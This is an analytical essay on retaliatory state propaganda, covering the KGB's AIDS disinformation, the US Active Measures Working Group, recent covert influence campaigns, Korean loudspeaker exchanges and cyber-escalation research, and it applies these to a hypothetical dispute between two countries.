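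In September 1985 the KGB sent a telegram asking Bulgaria's security service to help spread the story that the United States had created AIDS. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring published the telegram in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. That October a Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, repeated the accusation and cited the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, which made the Soviet story appear to come from India. The following year a scientific-looking brochure by Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, and his wife Lilli circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe. It denied that AIDS came from Africa, which many African readers welcomed, and newspapers in 25 African countries carried Segal's claims. Other versions described AIDS as a weapon against black people, or warned countries with American bases that the soldiers were spreading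 it. By late 1987, according to the historian Thomas Boghardt, the story had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries.

The extent of the Stasi's role in this is uncertain. Boghardt, relying partly on the former Stasi officer Günter Bohnsack, holds that the Stasi's disinformation department supplied Segal with much of his material. Selvage and Nehring point out that Bohnsack's office was not directly involved. He also seems to have got the code name wrong, since the operation appears in the files as "Denver" and never as "Infektion", the name that became famous. Stasi officers told their Bulgarian colleagues that they had drawn Segal to the subject, and hinted that they had helped to copy and distribute the brochure. But intelligence officers have reasons to exaggerate their successes to allies. Segal always maintained that he had begun on his own, and a man who sincerely believed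 the theory wouldn't have needed much steering. About 90 per cent of the foreign intelligence branch's files are gone, so the question may stay open. Selvage judges in a later article, introduced by The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, that the campaign worked even better than the KGB and the Stasi had first expected.

### The American reply

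In the mid-1970s the US government had no organised way of exposing Soviet disinformation. Officials didn't want to endanger arms control talks over a few forgeries, the CIA was recovering from scandals about its own covert operations, and diplomats thought that denying a lie would only give it credibility. Soviet active measures expanded through these years, much as the deterrence model would predict, but the KGB also had internal reasons to produce more, since it expected every foreign intelligence officer to spend a quarter of his time on them.

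The Reagan administration set up the Active Measures Working Group in 1981 as a part-time committee with no budget of its own. In it, the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the United States Information Agency (USIA), which ran public diplomacy, pooled what they knew. Schoen and Lamb call its method "Report-Analyze-Publicize". American offices abroad sent in suspicious documents and stories, and analysts looked for slips such as an outdated cable format or a place name transliterated from Russian. The group then published the fake and explained how analysts had identified it, or sent a team to brief foreign journalists and intelligence services.

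Dennis Kux, the first chairman of the US Active Measures Working Group, wanted each public accusation to be strong enough to "get a grand jury indictment". This caution helped the group avoid a false accusation in 1983, when a tape surfaced of a supposed conversation between Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The group announced that the tape was fake and nearly linked it to Soviet disinformation, but held back because it made Thatcher look bad and Soviet forgers usually targeted Reagan. Six months later, the British rock band Crass admitted making it in a studio.

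The group punished the Soviet Union by openly embarrassing it, rather than retaliating in kind. A separate, classified committee at the National Security Council used a wider range of methods, so the United States may also have been running covert replies, but Schoen and Lamb don't describe any.

In August 1987 the group published a report debunking the AIDS story. When Secretary of State George Shultz visited Moscow that October, Mikhail Gorbachev held up a marked copy and complained that it amounted to "nourishing hatred" of the Soviet Union. Shultz, who hadn't read it, refused to apologise and said the Soviet stories about AIDS were "bum dope". Within days the Soviet government promised to disavow the accusation, and in November Soviet scientists did so in the official press. Gorbachev later took Charles Wick, the head of USIA, aside and told him there would be no more disinformation.

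In September 1988 Wick agreed with Valentin Falin, the head of the Soviet press agency Novosti, to hold regular meetings at which each side could challenge false stories in the other's media. The two sides added a fax link in November so they could send complaints faster. Falin was an unlikely partner because in June 1987 he had told a USIA official that, given how Americans had treated Native Americans and Japanese Americans, a US ethnic weapon sounded "pretty logical".

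### Why the Soviet Union backed down

Either exposure had made the AIDS story too damaging for the Soviet Union to keep spreading, or Gorbachev wanted better relations with the United States for other reasons and the story was an obstacle.

Exposing Soviet propaganda did little on its own to deter it. The working group detected four Soviet forgeries in 1980, seven in 1981, nine in 1982 and twelve in 1983. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, since the group had asked American offices to report everything they found. But Schoen and Lamb, who admire the group, conclude that six years of publicity had not made the Soviet Union less willing to fabricate stories.

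Gorbachev's arrival alone did not end the KGB's AIDS disinformation campaign. He took power in March 1985, the KGB relaunched the story that September, and it spread furthest during his first two and a half years. Boghardt finds that Gorbachev broadly supported the active measures programme at this stage and did not interfere with it.

By autumn 1987, however, Gorbachev had more to lose. He was weeks away from signing a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Washington. AIDS had reached the Soviet Union, and American officials refused to cooperate on AIDS research as long as Soviet media blamed the United States for the disease. Boghardt thinks this threat to scientific cooperation made Moscow listen. Exposure probably mattered because it tied a particular lie to things Gorbachev wanted. The same report would have been a much weaker threat to Yuri Andropov, an earlier Soviet leader,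 who was convinced that the United States was planning a nuclear war.

Schoen and Lamb credit the working group with speeding up Gorbachev's decision, but concede that he might eventually have reached it anyway. That seems about right. They interviewed many of the group's members, and some of their larger claims are harder to accept. For example, they suggest that the group deserves credit for a rise in Soviet spending on active measures, which unnamed insiders estimated at as much as fivefold.

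Exposing Soviet disinformation also caused problems for the United States. One well-placed source told Schoen and Lamb that Shultz came home annoyed and ordered his department never to produce such a report again, and Congress then moved the task to USIA. The Soviet retreat was partial, since the KGB continued with other disinformation, and no one could take back the AIDS story. Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's role in 1992, but the French edition of Sputnik, the Russian state outlet, was still citing Segal's theory in 2018. Researchers in South Africa and the United States have since linked belief in AIDS conspiracies to riskier sex and to avoiding tests and treatment, and many of the people harmed had no part in the Cold War dispute.

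### What slowed the exchange down

The CIA group LCCASSOCK sent out forged letters to disrupt an East German party congress in July 1958, and the KGB responded in December with its jazz-magazine joke. Five months was not unusually slow for work that depended on limited staff and specialist knowledge. In 1985, the KGB's disinformation department had about 80 officers at headquarters and another 30 to 40 at Novosti, while the Stasi's had about 60. Forging an East German police magazine required detailed knowledge of the police, so other CIA groups had to interview officers who had defected.

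Ideas also had to get through the bureaucracy. An East European officer who defected in 1968 recalled that his service rejected most proposals at the first stage, and that the people who had written the rest then had to defend them before a panel looking for weaknesses. Specialists wrote the text in their own language, managers approved it, and translators turned it into English that was sometimes slightly off, such as "virus flu" in the *Patriot* letter. The service then needed an editor willing to print it and others willing to copy it. Finding out whether anything had worked took even longer. LCCASSOCK counted readers' letters and posted control letters to learn how much of its mail the East German censors were stopping.

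Language models have largely ended the shortage of writers and translators, and social media lets people publish without waiting for an editor. Platforms also show within minutes how many people have shared a post. Trust is still hard to gain. The KGB could not have manufactured Segal's sincerity or his career, and the Burke Institute's operators faced the same problem.

The approval panel is different because it was a choice, and a government can keep one only if it accepts the delay. At the pace of the jazz-magazine reply, the two sides had time for about three moves in the eighteen months between the party congress and the end of LCCASSOCK's operations. At one move a week, they would have made nearly eighty. No panel could have examined each of those as closely, and officials would have had far less time to notice that the other side had misunderstood the previous move.

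## What happened when states recently answered propaganda with propaganda?

Replies to propaganda have become faster since the Cold War. The KGB took five months to answer a batch of CIA forgeries in 1958. In 2019, twenty days after Facebook exposed a group of Russian trolls, a network of fake accounts linked to people in the French military launched a campaign against them. Despite the quick reply, the two networks fought only with propaganda. Of the four recent cases with the best public evidence, only the one in Korea, which began with loudspeaker broadcasts, led to military force.

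### Trolls against trolls in the Central African Republic

By 2019 France was losing influence to Russia in the Central African Republic, a former French colony. Much of the Russian effort came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency. On 30 October 2019 Facebook removed several networks linked to him in Africa. *More-Troll Kombat* (2020), by the network-analysis company Graphika and researchers at Stanford, concludes that the French operation was partly a direct reaction to that exposure.

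The French-linked accounts had been posting about the Central African Republic since the first half of 2019, mostly about France's contribution to peace and the progress of the local army. On 19 November they released a video of a Russian in a fur hat paying for a news article. The next day a fake account with a photograph of Muhammad Ali opened a Facebook group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique". From then on, the network's posts about the country were almost entirely about Russian trolls.

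Between January and March 2020 the Russian operation created more than 40 accounts and pages about the country. Graphika thinks the Russians were rebuilding what Facebook had removed and would have done so even without the French campaign, although anyone who knew only the dates would probably have called it retaliation.

The two networks fought each other directly. They posted in the same groups, accused each other of being foreign trolls, and ran image searches to prove the other side's profile pictures were stolen. Prigozhin's mining company had sponsored a children's cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues an African lion from hyenas. The French-linked network replied with a cartoon about the people making that cartoon. One of its characters is an animator who doesn't know which country she is working on.

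In May 2020, a fake Russian persona complained that a fake French persona, "Martin Kossipé", had tried to recruit him for a team of anti-Russian journalists. Graphika could not establish whether this had happened. If it had, the French operators either failed to recognise a rival or were trying to trap him.

French and Russian networks both faked evidence. In October 2020, French-linked accounts shared a photograph of Russian military medics arriving in Kyrgyzstan to help with COVID-19 and presented it as 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. Someone had reversed the picture and altered its colours. A Russian-linked account posed as a repentant former journalist from Corbeau News, a local publication critical of Russia, and accused the publication of lying. Each network also denounced real users as trolls, so uninvolved people had to defend themselves against false accusations.

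Few local people saw the French-linked content. The most popular French-linked group about the country had 34 followers, and the videos mostly drew fewer than 100 views each. The most popular Russian page, devoted to President Faustin-Archange Touadéra, had 50,000 followers. The Russian network spent about $38,000 on advertising across all its pages, and some of the page's followers may have been fake. But even if nine in ten were, the page would still have had nearly 150 times as many followers as the French-linked group.

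The exchange ended in December 2020, when Facebook removed both networks. Facebook linked the French one to "individuals associated with French military" but did not attribute it to the French state or its armed forces, and Graphika found no evidence of institutional involvement. The network may have been official retaliation, or the work of officers acting on their own initiative. If it was official, it went against a 2018 report published on the French foreign ministry's website, which warned that covert attempts at "manipulating the manipulators" could destroy a government's credibility and strengthen its opponents.

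The campaign was too small to punish anyone, and it did not drive the Russians out of the country's media. The Wagner-founded station that Anthropic described in 2026 was still broadcasting anti-French material. But the campaign did not start a spiral of escalation. Although the accusations became more elaborate over the year, the Russian network added few accounts about the country after March. Both networks addressed Central Africans, so neither government had to worry that the other was turning its own citizens or soldiers against it.

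### Russia's grievances in 2016

A government may also believe it is retaliating when the other side has done nothing. *Russia and the U.S. Presidential Election* (Theohary and Welt, 2017) notes that in January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the 2016 US presidential election. Their declassified assessment, as quoted by Sports Illustrated (2017), said Putin had publicly described both the Panama Papers (a leak of documents about secret offshore companies) and the exposure of doping among Russian Olympic athletes as "US-directed efforts to defame Russia". The assessment suggested that he wanted to use disclosures of his own to make the United States look hypocritical. According to The Journal, it added that he blamed Hillary Clinton for inciting protests against him in 2011 and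 2012.

If Putin believed what he said, publishing stolen Democratic Party e-mails would have seemed to him a reply in kind to an earlier damaging leak. Most Americans would have seen no connection, because journalists had published the Panama Papers and international sports bodies had investigated the doping. The spiral model centers on this kind of misperception, and this case is especially hard to correct. American officials can promise to stop their own operations, but they can't stop reporters from investigating Russia, and a leader who assumes that the reporters take orders from Washington won't believe the promise.

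The evidence for retaliation is strongest in a related operation, the 2016 cyberattacks on the World Anti-Doping Agency. American intelligence officials called the attacks "apparent retaliation" for the doping allegations, according to GigaLaw's *U.S. Intelligence Report Also Links Russia to Doping Attacks* (2017). The choice of target supports their view, because someone without a grievance about doping would have little reason to attack an anti-doping agency.

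The case is weaker for the election campaign itself. A post on the blog emptywheel (2017) treated the passage about the Panama Papers as a description of Putin's retaliation, but the motive given in the assessment was only an inference from his public remarks. A leader planning an unprovoked operation also has good reason to say that he was provoked. Outsiders could not check much of the reasoning because the public version was half the length of the classified one. In *American Unintelligence on Russia*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, Rothrock (2017) called the document a disappointment.

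The timing also complicates the claim that Russia was retaliating. The assessment dated Russian intelligence's access to the Democratic National Committee's network to July 2015, nine months before the Panama Papers appeared. That break-in may have been ordinary espionage, so the grievances could still explain why Russia later published the stolen material. But the assessment also said Russia wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Clinton's chances, and either aim would have been reason enough. Retaliation was plausibly one of Putin's motives, but nobody has shown that he would have held back without it.

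The Obama administration argued for months about how to respond to the Russian operation and settled on sanctions and expulsions, not propaganda. But the operation strengthened the position of US officials who wanted to revive Cold War-style covert propaganda, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). In 2019 President Trump authorised the CIA to use fake accounts on Chinese social media to turn people against their government. China was the first known target of the campaigns that the Russian operation had helped to justify.

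### The Pentagon and the Chinese vaccines

In March 2020 Chinese officials claimed, without evidence, that an American soldier might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan. They also suggested that the virus came from Fort Detrick, the army laboratory that the KGB had blamed for AIDS. Chinese intelligence operatives promoted the story through fake accounts, according to a US Justice Department complaint.

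The US military began its own campaign that spring from a psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida. At least 300 accounts on X, most of them created that summer, posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first vaccine to reach the Philippines. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran a version aimed at Muslims. Its accounts spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

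Reuters described the campaign as "payback" for Beijing's accusations, but the officers had other motives too. China was promising vaccines to poorer countries while the United States vaccinated its own citizens first, and American commanders feared losing influence across South-East Asia. "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's," one senior officer told Reuters. The general who pressed for the campaign had long wanted more propaganda operations, and he might well have proposed something similar even if Chinese officials had never mentioned Fort Detrick.

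At least six senior American diplomats objected, and one argued that the United States was "stooping lower than the Chinese". The Pentagon had previously needed embassy approval for peacetime psychological operations, but commanders found this too slow when they wanted to answer Chinese messages. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, signed a secret order that let them proceed without it. The embassies had served as a check, much like the panels that criticised proposals in Cold War intelligence services, and the Pentagon gave up that check partly for speed.

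Any harm fell mainly on people outside the dispute. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated 2.1 million of its 114 million people, and almost 24,000 had died of COVID-19. Those figures don't measure the campaign's effect, because Sinovac's vaccine had arrived only in March and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over one for dengue fever. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. Still, the officers were trying to make people afraid of the main vaccine available to them during a pandemic, and one said that they "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective".

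The campaign ended because of complaints from Facebook, not because of any Chinese response. Facebook's staff identified the accounts in the summer of 2020 and complained to the Pentagon, which promised to stop the COVID-19 propaganda but didn't. After President Biden took office, Facebook complained to the National Security Council, which ordered the military to stop in spring 2021. Some of the anti-vaccine posts continued through April, and other deceptive messages about COVID-19 continued into the summer.

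A Pentagon review later found that commanders had too little control over their contractors. It also found other political messages that a senior defence official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military purpose. The Pentagon withdrew parts of Esper's order, told commanders to work closely with American diplomats again, and restricted campaigns aimed at whole populations.

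When Reuters revealed the anti-vaccine campaign in June 2024, former Filipino health officials were furious. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had long accused the United States of manipulating social media, and the campaign gave it a well-documented example. The Pentagon continued such work. Four months before the story appeared, the contractor that had handled the campaign won a $493 million contract to keep providing covert influence services. The government had tightened its rules after the campaign was exposed internally, but the review had also criticised the contractor for hiding the accounts badly, a complaint that better concealment would address just as well.

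### Loudspeakers, balloons and drones in Korea

North and South Korea have used propaganda against each other for decades, much of it openly. The South's border loudspeakers play K-pop, foreign news and criticism of the North's leaders to soldiers and villagers on the other side. The North has long treated the broadcasts as an act of war, according to *Seoul mulls 'proportionate measure' over Pyongyang's loudspeaker threat* (Park, 2026).

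On 4 August 2015, landmines maimed two South Korean soldiers on the southern side of the border. South Korea blamed the North and six days later turned its propaganda loudspeakers back on after eleven years. On 20 August the North fired artillery across the border and the South returned fire. The North then gave the South 48 hours to switch off the speakers. Officials from both sides met in the border village of Panmunjom. On 25 August the North expressed regret for the soldiers' injuries, and the South agreed to stop broadcasting unless an "abnormal" situation arose.

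This is the best recent evidence that retaliatory propaganda can win a concession. The broadcasts bothered the North's leaders, everyone knew the South was responsible, and the South could offer to stop them at once. But the South got an expression of regret only after an artillery exchange that might have become much worse. The settlement also lasted less than five months, until the North tested a nuclear device in January 2016 and the South turned the speakers on again. The South switched them off in April 2018, just before a summit at which the two countries' leaders agreed to remove the equipment.

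In May 2024 North Korea began floating balloons full of rubbish into South Korea. It called them a response to the propaganda leaflets that South Korean activists had been sending north by balloon. The activists were private citizens, but the North held the South Korean government responsible. The South resumed its loudspeaker broadcasts, briefly in June and then regularly from 21 July, with 24 fixed and 16 mobile speakers, according to *North Korea halts loudspeaker broadcasts following South's lead*. The North responded by broadcasting the sounds of howling animals and gongs, DW reported. *A battle of sounds stops at the inter-Korean border* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that a grandmother in a South Korean farming village said the noises frightened her family into staying indoors.

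In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets. The South's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, denied it, then his ministry refused to confirm or deny it. The facts became public only after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law that December and fell from power. In June 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon had ordered the flights to create a pretext for martial law. The court said he and his co-defendants had used "psychological warfare to incite North Korea and induce a provocation", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026). His lawyers argued that the drones were a legitimate response to the North's rubbish balloons.

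On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 but agreed about his motive. Press accounts differ on the reason for the reduction. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) emphasised that the judges interpreted the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, as requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. AsiaOne's *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026) reported that the judges did find such damage and reduced the sentence because they treated two charges as one offence. Yoon has also received a life sentence for insurrection, and the court is due to rule on that appeal in January.

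In both the deterrence and spiral models, the retaliating government would prefer the other side to back down. According to the courts, Yoon wanted the North to attack. The North's earlier propaganda gave him a respectable explanation for the flights, and the ministry's evasions hid them from his own public. The plan failed partly because the North did not attack, even though it called the leaflets an act of war. It blew up roads near the border on 15 October, but it had announced that it was cutting them off before it accused the South of sending the drones.

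The broadcasts stopped when the South's next president, Lee Jae-myung, kept a campaign promise. He took office on 4 June 2025, and the South turned off its speakers a week later. The North's noise stopped the following day, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea halts loudspeaker border broadcasts day after South Korea’s suspension* (2025). The two governments had signed no agreement. Each could listen to check whether the other had stopped, which would be impossible with covert accounts.

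On 21 September 2026, a mine explosion tested this arrangement by injuring three South Korean soldiers on their own side of the border. The trigger was almost the same as in 2015, and the North again denied responsibility. But the South kept its loudspeakers off and said it would write to the UN Security Council. Instead, the North threatened to resume broadcasting. Kim Yo-jong, its leader's sister, said on 21 October that speakers would operate along the whole border within the month. The South promised a "proportionate measure" without saying what it would be.

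The next day she said only that the speakers would go on standby. The journalist Kim (2026) reported in *Kim Yo-jong Warned of Resuming Loudspeakers in October* that by 1 November the South's military had not confirmed any broadcasts and its intelligence service had rejected villagers' reports of hearing one. The North may have wanted calm while it finished fortifying the border. The South's restraint may also have helped, but a single autumn is too little evidence to be sure.

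### What stayed online and what did not

In these cases, open propaganda led to artillery fire and covert propaganda did not, even though covert propaganda involves more deception and is easier to misread. Location and audience probably explain much of the difference. South Korea was addressing North Korean soldiers at one of the most heavily armed borders in the world, with equipment that North Korea could shell. The French-linked and American campaigns tried to persuade people in third countries. Russia did target Americans directly in 2016, but it did so from beyond the range of any border artillery.

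Belmark's campaign among Arvian conscripts would be covert and online, like the French one, but its audience would be closer to that of the Korean loudspeakers. The small following of "Anti fake news Centrafrique" should not reassure Belmark's ministers much if Arvia's generals think their soldiers are paying attention to the campaign.

Counter-propaganda rarely stopped the other side. Only South Korea's broadcasts in 2015 clearly won a concession from the government they targeted. Facebook ended the contest in the Central African Republic and helped to end the vaccine campaign, but only after a new administration in Washington acted on the company's complaint did that campaign stop. In Korea, negotiators ended the first round, an upcoming summit led to the end of the second, and a newly elected president ended the third. Russia's election interference had no comparable end, and its influence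 operations have continued.

Four cases cannot show how often retaliation leads to violence, especially since researchers know about them for unusual reasons. Facebook happened to control the platform that both networks in Africa were using, the Pentagon's contractor was careless, and Yoon's government collapsed. Violent cases are also much harder to hide. Suppose that states had 100 exchanges of propaganda and five led to military force. If the public learned about all five of those but only one in ten of the other 95, the share of known cases that involved force would be

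5 ÷ (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34 per cent,

when the true figure was 5 per cent.

States can also hide violence, as Romania did for years with its part in the Munich radio bombing. Successful deterrence would be even harder to detect. If a government's covert warning led a rival to drop a planned campaign, platforms would have no fake accounts to find, and neither government would have much reason to talk about it.

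## Does the record of cyber conflict give reason to expect restraint?

States have attacked each other's computers for decades, so researchers have a much longer record of cyber conflict than of propaganda exchanges. Cyberattacks resemble influence operations in that governments can disown them and they rarely kill anyone. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, conclude that conflict within cyberspace has steadily intensified but has not yet escalated beyond it. This should reassure Belmark's ministers only if whatever has restrained hackers would also restrain propagandists.

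### Why hacking has not led to war

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness produced perhaps the most comprehensive statistical study of cyber incidents between rival states. They found that governments tend to respond only to lower-level incidents, and that most responses try to check the intrusion rather than escalate. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, reviewed this research and agreed that no state had answered another's cyberattack with military force. Jervis wrote the classic account of spirals, and both authors normally side with the pessimists, so their agreement carries some weight. Some governments may have retaliated in secret, which would leave those responses out of the data, but a war could hardly have gone unnoticed.

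In June 2019 Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, but he let a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems go ahead. He expected Iran not to respond violently, and it didn't. Healey and Jervis use the term "pressure release" for this effect, in which a leader who feels compelled to act can do so without killing anyone. A covert influence operation could give Belmark's cabinet a similar outlet, though a less satisfying one, because ministers who wanted voters to know they had hit back would have to reveal the campaign. Revealing it would put Arvia's leaders under pressure to respond.

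Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan have a more technical explanation for the restraint. They argue that cyberattacks are a poor tool for escalation, even for a government that wants to escalate. The right attack may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, and its effects are uncertain and often limited. Using it also reveals the weakness it exploits, which the target can then fix. Few military responses would be appropriate to a cyberattack, so going from cyberattacks to military force would be a large step.

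Uncertain effects are probably a bigger problem for influence operations than for cyber operations, since a hacker can at least see whether a server has gone down. But uncertain effects also make an operation less useful as punishment. The Cato Institute describes American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests that demonstrated US capability without causing escalation, but failed to halt the weapons programme.

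Public opinion may be another restraint. In experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were far more reluctant to escalate after cyberattacks than after conventional or nuclear attacks with the same impact. They call this gap a firebreak against escalation. But according to The World's *Ladder theory* (2022), Americans' responses to cyberattacks depend largely on how much harm the attack did and who launched it. An influence operation does no physical damage and resembles a bombing even less than a cyberattack does, so it should produce little public demand for force. This is an inference from experiments about hacking, though, and people may react differently to being lied to.

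### Competition within unspoken limits

Since 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in cyberspace, has followed a strategy called persistent engagement. It routinely operates against rivals so that they have to put more resources into defence and have fewer left for attacks. The older approach was to keep powerful cyberattacks in reserve and threaten to use them. In 2018, the command used persistent engagement against a propaganda organisation, the Internet Research Agency.

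Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who helped develop the idea, argue that rivals have "tacitly agreed on lower and upper bounds" for such competition. Governments design their operations to do damage without amounting to force or an armed attack under international law, because neither side wants a war. Each should learn through repeated contact what the other will tolerate. On this view, Belmark should answer the hospital rumours promptly and keep answering, and the two countries would eventually settle into a routine.

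The upper limit is harder to find for propaganda. Hackers can approach the legal definition of an armed attack by cutting off electricity or disabling a hospital, and both governments can see them getting closer. Fake accounts that pose as pensioners and complain about corruption come nowhere near it. Arvia and Belmark would need to set lower limits, such as not targeting each other's soldiers, and they would have to work these out through accounts that both governments deny running. Even in cyber conflict, governments disagree about what is proportionate. According to a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, these differences make it difficult for Washington to understand other governments' reasoning or explain its own. In the same discussion, Fischerkeller wrote that policymakers need to know the conditions under which cyber campaigns improve or undermine security.

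Critics doubt that the routine will be stable. An article in Lawfare argues that the main cyber powers want incompatible things: Putin needs to disrupt the West to feel secure, Xi Jinping believes he must steal technology and threaten American infrastructure, and the United States doesn't want to give up its advantage. It expects an escalatory spiral because all three are used to easy gains at little risk. Healey and Jervis point out that persistent engagement reduces conflict only if rivals respond to pressure by backing off, and they might see it as a challenge instead. This is the old disagreement between the deterrence and spiral models, which persistent engagement has not settled.

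### When restraint could fail

For Healey and Jervis, asking whether cyberattacks are escalatory is the wrong question, because the answer depends on the state of relations between the countries. The pressure-release effect belongs to periods of relative peace, or to disputes that both sides badly want to contain. They describe three ways in which it could fail:

- **Spark.** Cyberattacks become damaging enough to cause a crisis by themselves.
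- **Pull Out the Big Guns.** Crises over other matters become more frequent. Governments try more aggressive cyberattacks, and their targets are less willing to treat these as a harmless outlet.
- **Escalation Inversion.** In an acute crisis, leaders come to think that war is likely anyway. Cyberattacks seem to work best as a surprise, so each side is tempted to use them early, which makes war more likely.

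Their main evidence for the spark is that cyber conflict has kept growing. In 1988 the notable incidents were a computer worm and some German hackers who passed documents to the KGB. By 2018 Russia had twice cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter, and North Korea had wrecked the network of the film company Sony. The central American cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to 900 in 2011 and 6,200 in 2018. Its average doubling time over those twenty years was

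20 ÷ log₂(6,200 ÷ 25) ≈ 2.5 years.

Healey and Jervis concede that few of the incidents were provably retaliation for earlier ones, but they think a consistent trend is enough to show escalation. A trend seems too weak to show this. Governments would have hired more hackers as their economies moved online even if nobody had attacked them, and two rising trends don't show that each caused the other, any more than they did in Levin's count of election interventions. Changes in institutions are better evidence. Russian spies got into classified American networks in 2008, and the Pentagon created Cyber Command in 2010 in direct response to incidents like this. Other countries then set up their own commands. The feedback may therefore work more through budgets and organisations than through individual attacks.

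Healey and Singh, writing five years later, borrow two terms from control theory. Feedback gain is the size of a response relative to what prompted it, and feedback lag is the time before a response becomes noticeable. They argue that cyber conflict is most likely to turn into war when gain is high and lags are long. With a long lag, a government may suffer an attack in response to something it did long ago and never considered escalatory.

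Slowness gave both sides some protection in the Cold War, which seems to conflict with this, but the delays were of different kinds. Officials can use a month-long approval process to notice a mistake, but they are left guessing if an intelligence service takes a month to identify an attacker. Automation can eliminate the approval delay without making identification much faster. Belmark could have its reply online by the evening, while Arvia might still need weeks to work out who was behind the pensioners.

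The inversion applies less neatly to propaganda, because surprise matters less to an operation that depends on people trusting an account they have followed for months. Still, if Belmark already ran such accounts and Arvian conscripts followed them, its ministers would be most tempted to use them just as Arvia was mobilising, when a false order could do the most damage.

### What West Point cadets would do

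The effect of deniability is hard to isolate in the incident data because attacks differ in many other ways. Sukin and Hedgecock isolated it in an experiment on 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of whom would soon become army officers. Each cadet read about an attacker that crossed into Somalia and engaged American forces there, causing casualties among four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Sukin and Hedgecock randomly varied whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and whether it carried out an armed attack or a cyberattack. The six versions ranged from an armed attack by the Iranian army, which Iran would struggle to deny, to a cyberattack by insurgents who might have no state behind them.

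The cadets then chose a response. They could direct an armed attack, a cyberattack or sanctions at either a state or the insurgents, denounce the original attack, or do nothing. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to armed force, or from insurgents to a state. They counted it as proportional if it matched the original attack in both respects.

| Attack | Escalated | Proportional | De-escalated |
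|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Armed attack | 5.0% | 52.0% | 43.0% |
| By the Iranian army | 13.5% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| By insurgents, sponsored or not | 27.5% | 46.4% | 26.1% |

Deniable attacks clearly drew more escalation, but the gap between 40.7 and 5.0 per cent exaggerates the effect because the list of responses was limited in severity. No response on it would have counted as escalation after an armed attack by the Iranian army. Sukin and Hedgecock adjust for this by comparing the results with random choices. After a cyberattack by Iran's proxies, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same proxies, 9 per cent escalated, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. The adjustment reduces the difference between the two attacks from 45 percentage points to 31, which is still large.

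They also scored each response from −1 (de-escalation) to 1 (escalation). A cyberattack raised the average score by 0.53 compared with an armed attack. Sponsored insurgents raised it by 0.40 compared with the Iranian army, and insurgents with no named sponsor raised it by 0.39, so hiding the sponsor more thoroughly did not produce further escalation.

Cadets also responded more mildly to deniable attacks. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27 per cent wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 7 per cent when the attackers were Iran's proxies. Most cadets in the second group chose to retaliate against someone other than Iran, even though 71 per cent of them thought the proxies had strong ties to Iran. Many wrote that they wanted to discourage further attacks without starting a larger conflict. One wrote that "to do nothing lets them think it's okay to do it again", and recommended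 a cyberattack because an armed one might escalate too far.

The firebreak between cyber and armed conflict was fairly weak. A third of the cadets wanted to answer a cyberattack with armed force, while only 12 per cent wanted to answer an armed attack with a cyberattack. But the casualties were the same in every version, so a cadet who wanted an air strike after a lethal cyberattack was choosing a different kind of weapon, not necessarily a deadlier response. Influence operations usually kill nobody, and the share of officers who would want to bomb a country over fake accounts is surely far lower than a third. Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians, and these cadets were imagining a conflict with a much weaker country.

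The cadets' reasoning may apply to this case better than the percentages do. Like them, Belmark's cabinet thought that silence would invite more interference and that a heavy reply would be dangerous. If Arvia's advisers think the same way, both governments will find it easy to escalate by one more small step. Each cadet gave only one response, so the experiment can't show how many such steps the two sides would take.

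### Interference and the target's voters

Evidence on how voters react to election interference is closer to Belmark's situation. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) ran experiments on how Americans respond to learning that a foreign country has intervened in a US election. Even modest interference divided them by party. People were more likely to condemn it, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation if the foreign government had sided with the opposing party than if it had helped their own. They rejected a military response even when their own party was the target.

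President Trump showed this tolerance in June 2019, when ABC News asked whether he would accept information about his opponents from a foreign government. He replied, "It's not interference. They have information. I think I'd take it" (Tomz and Weeks, 2019, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*). Democrats in Congress objected at once.

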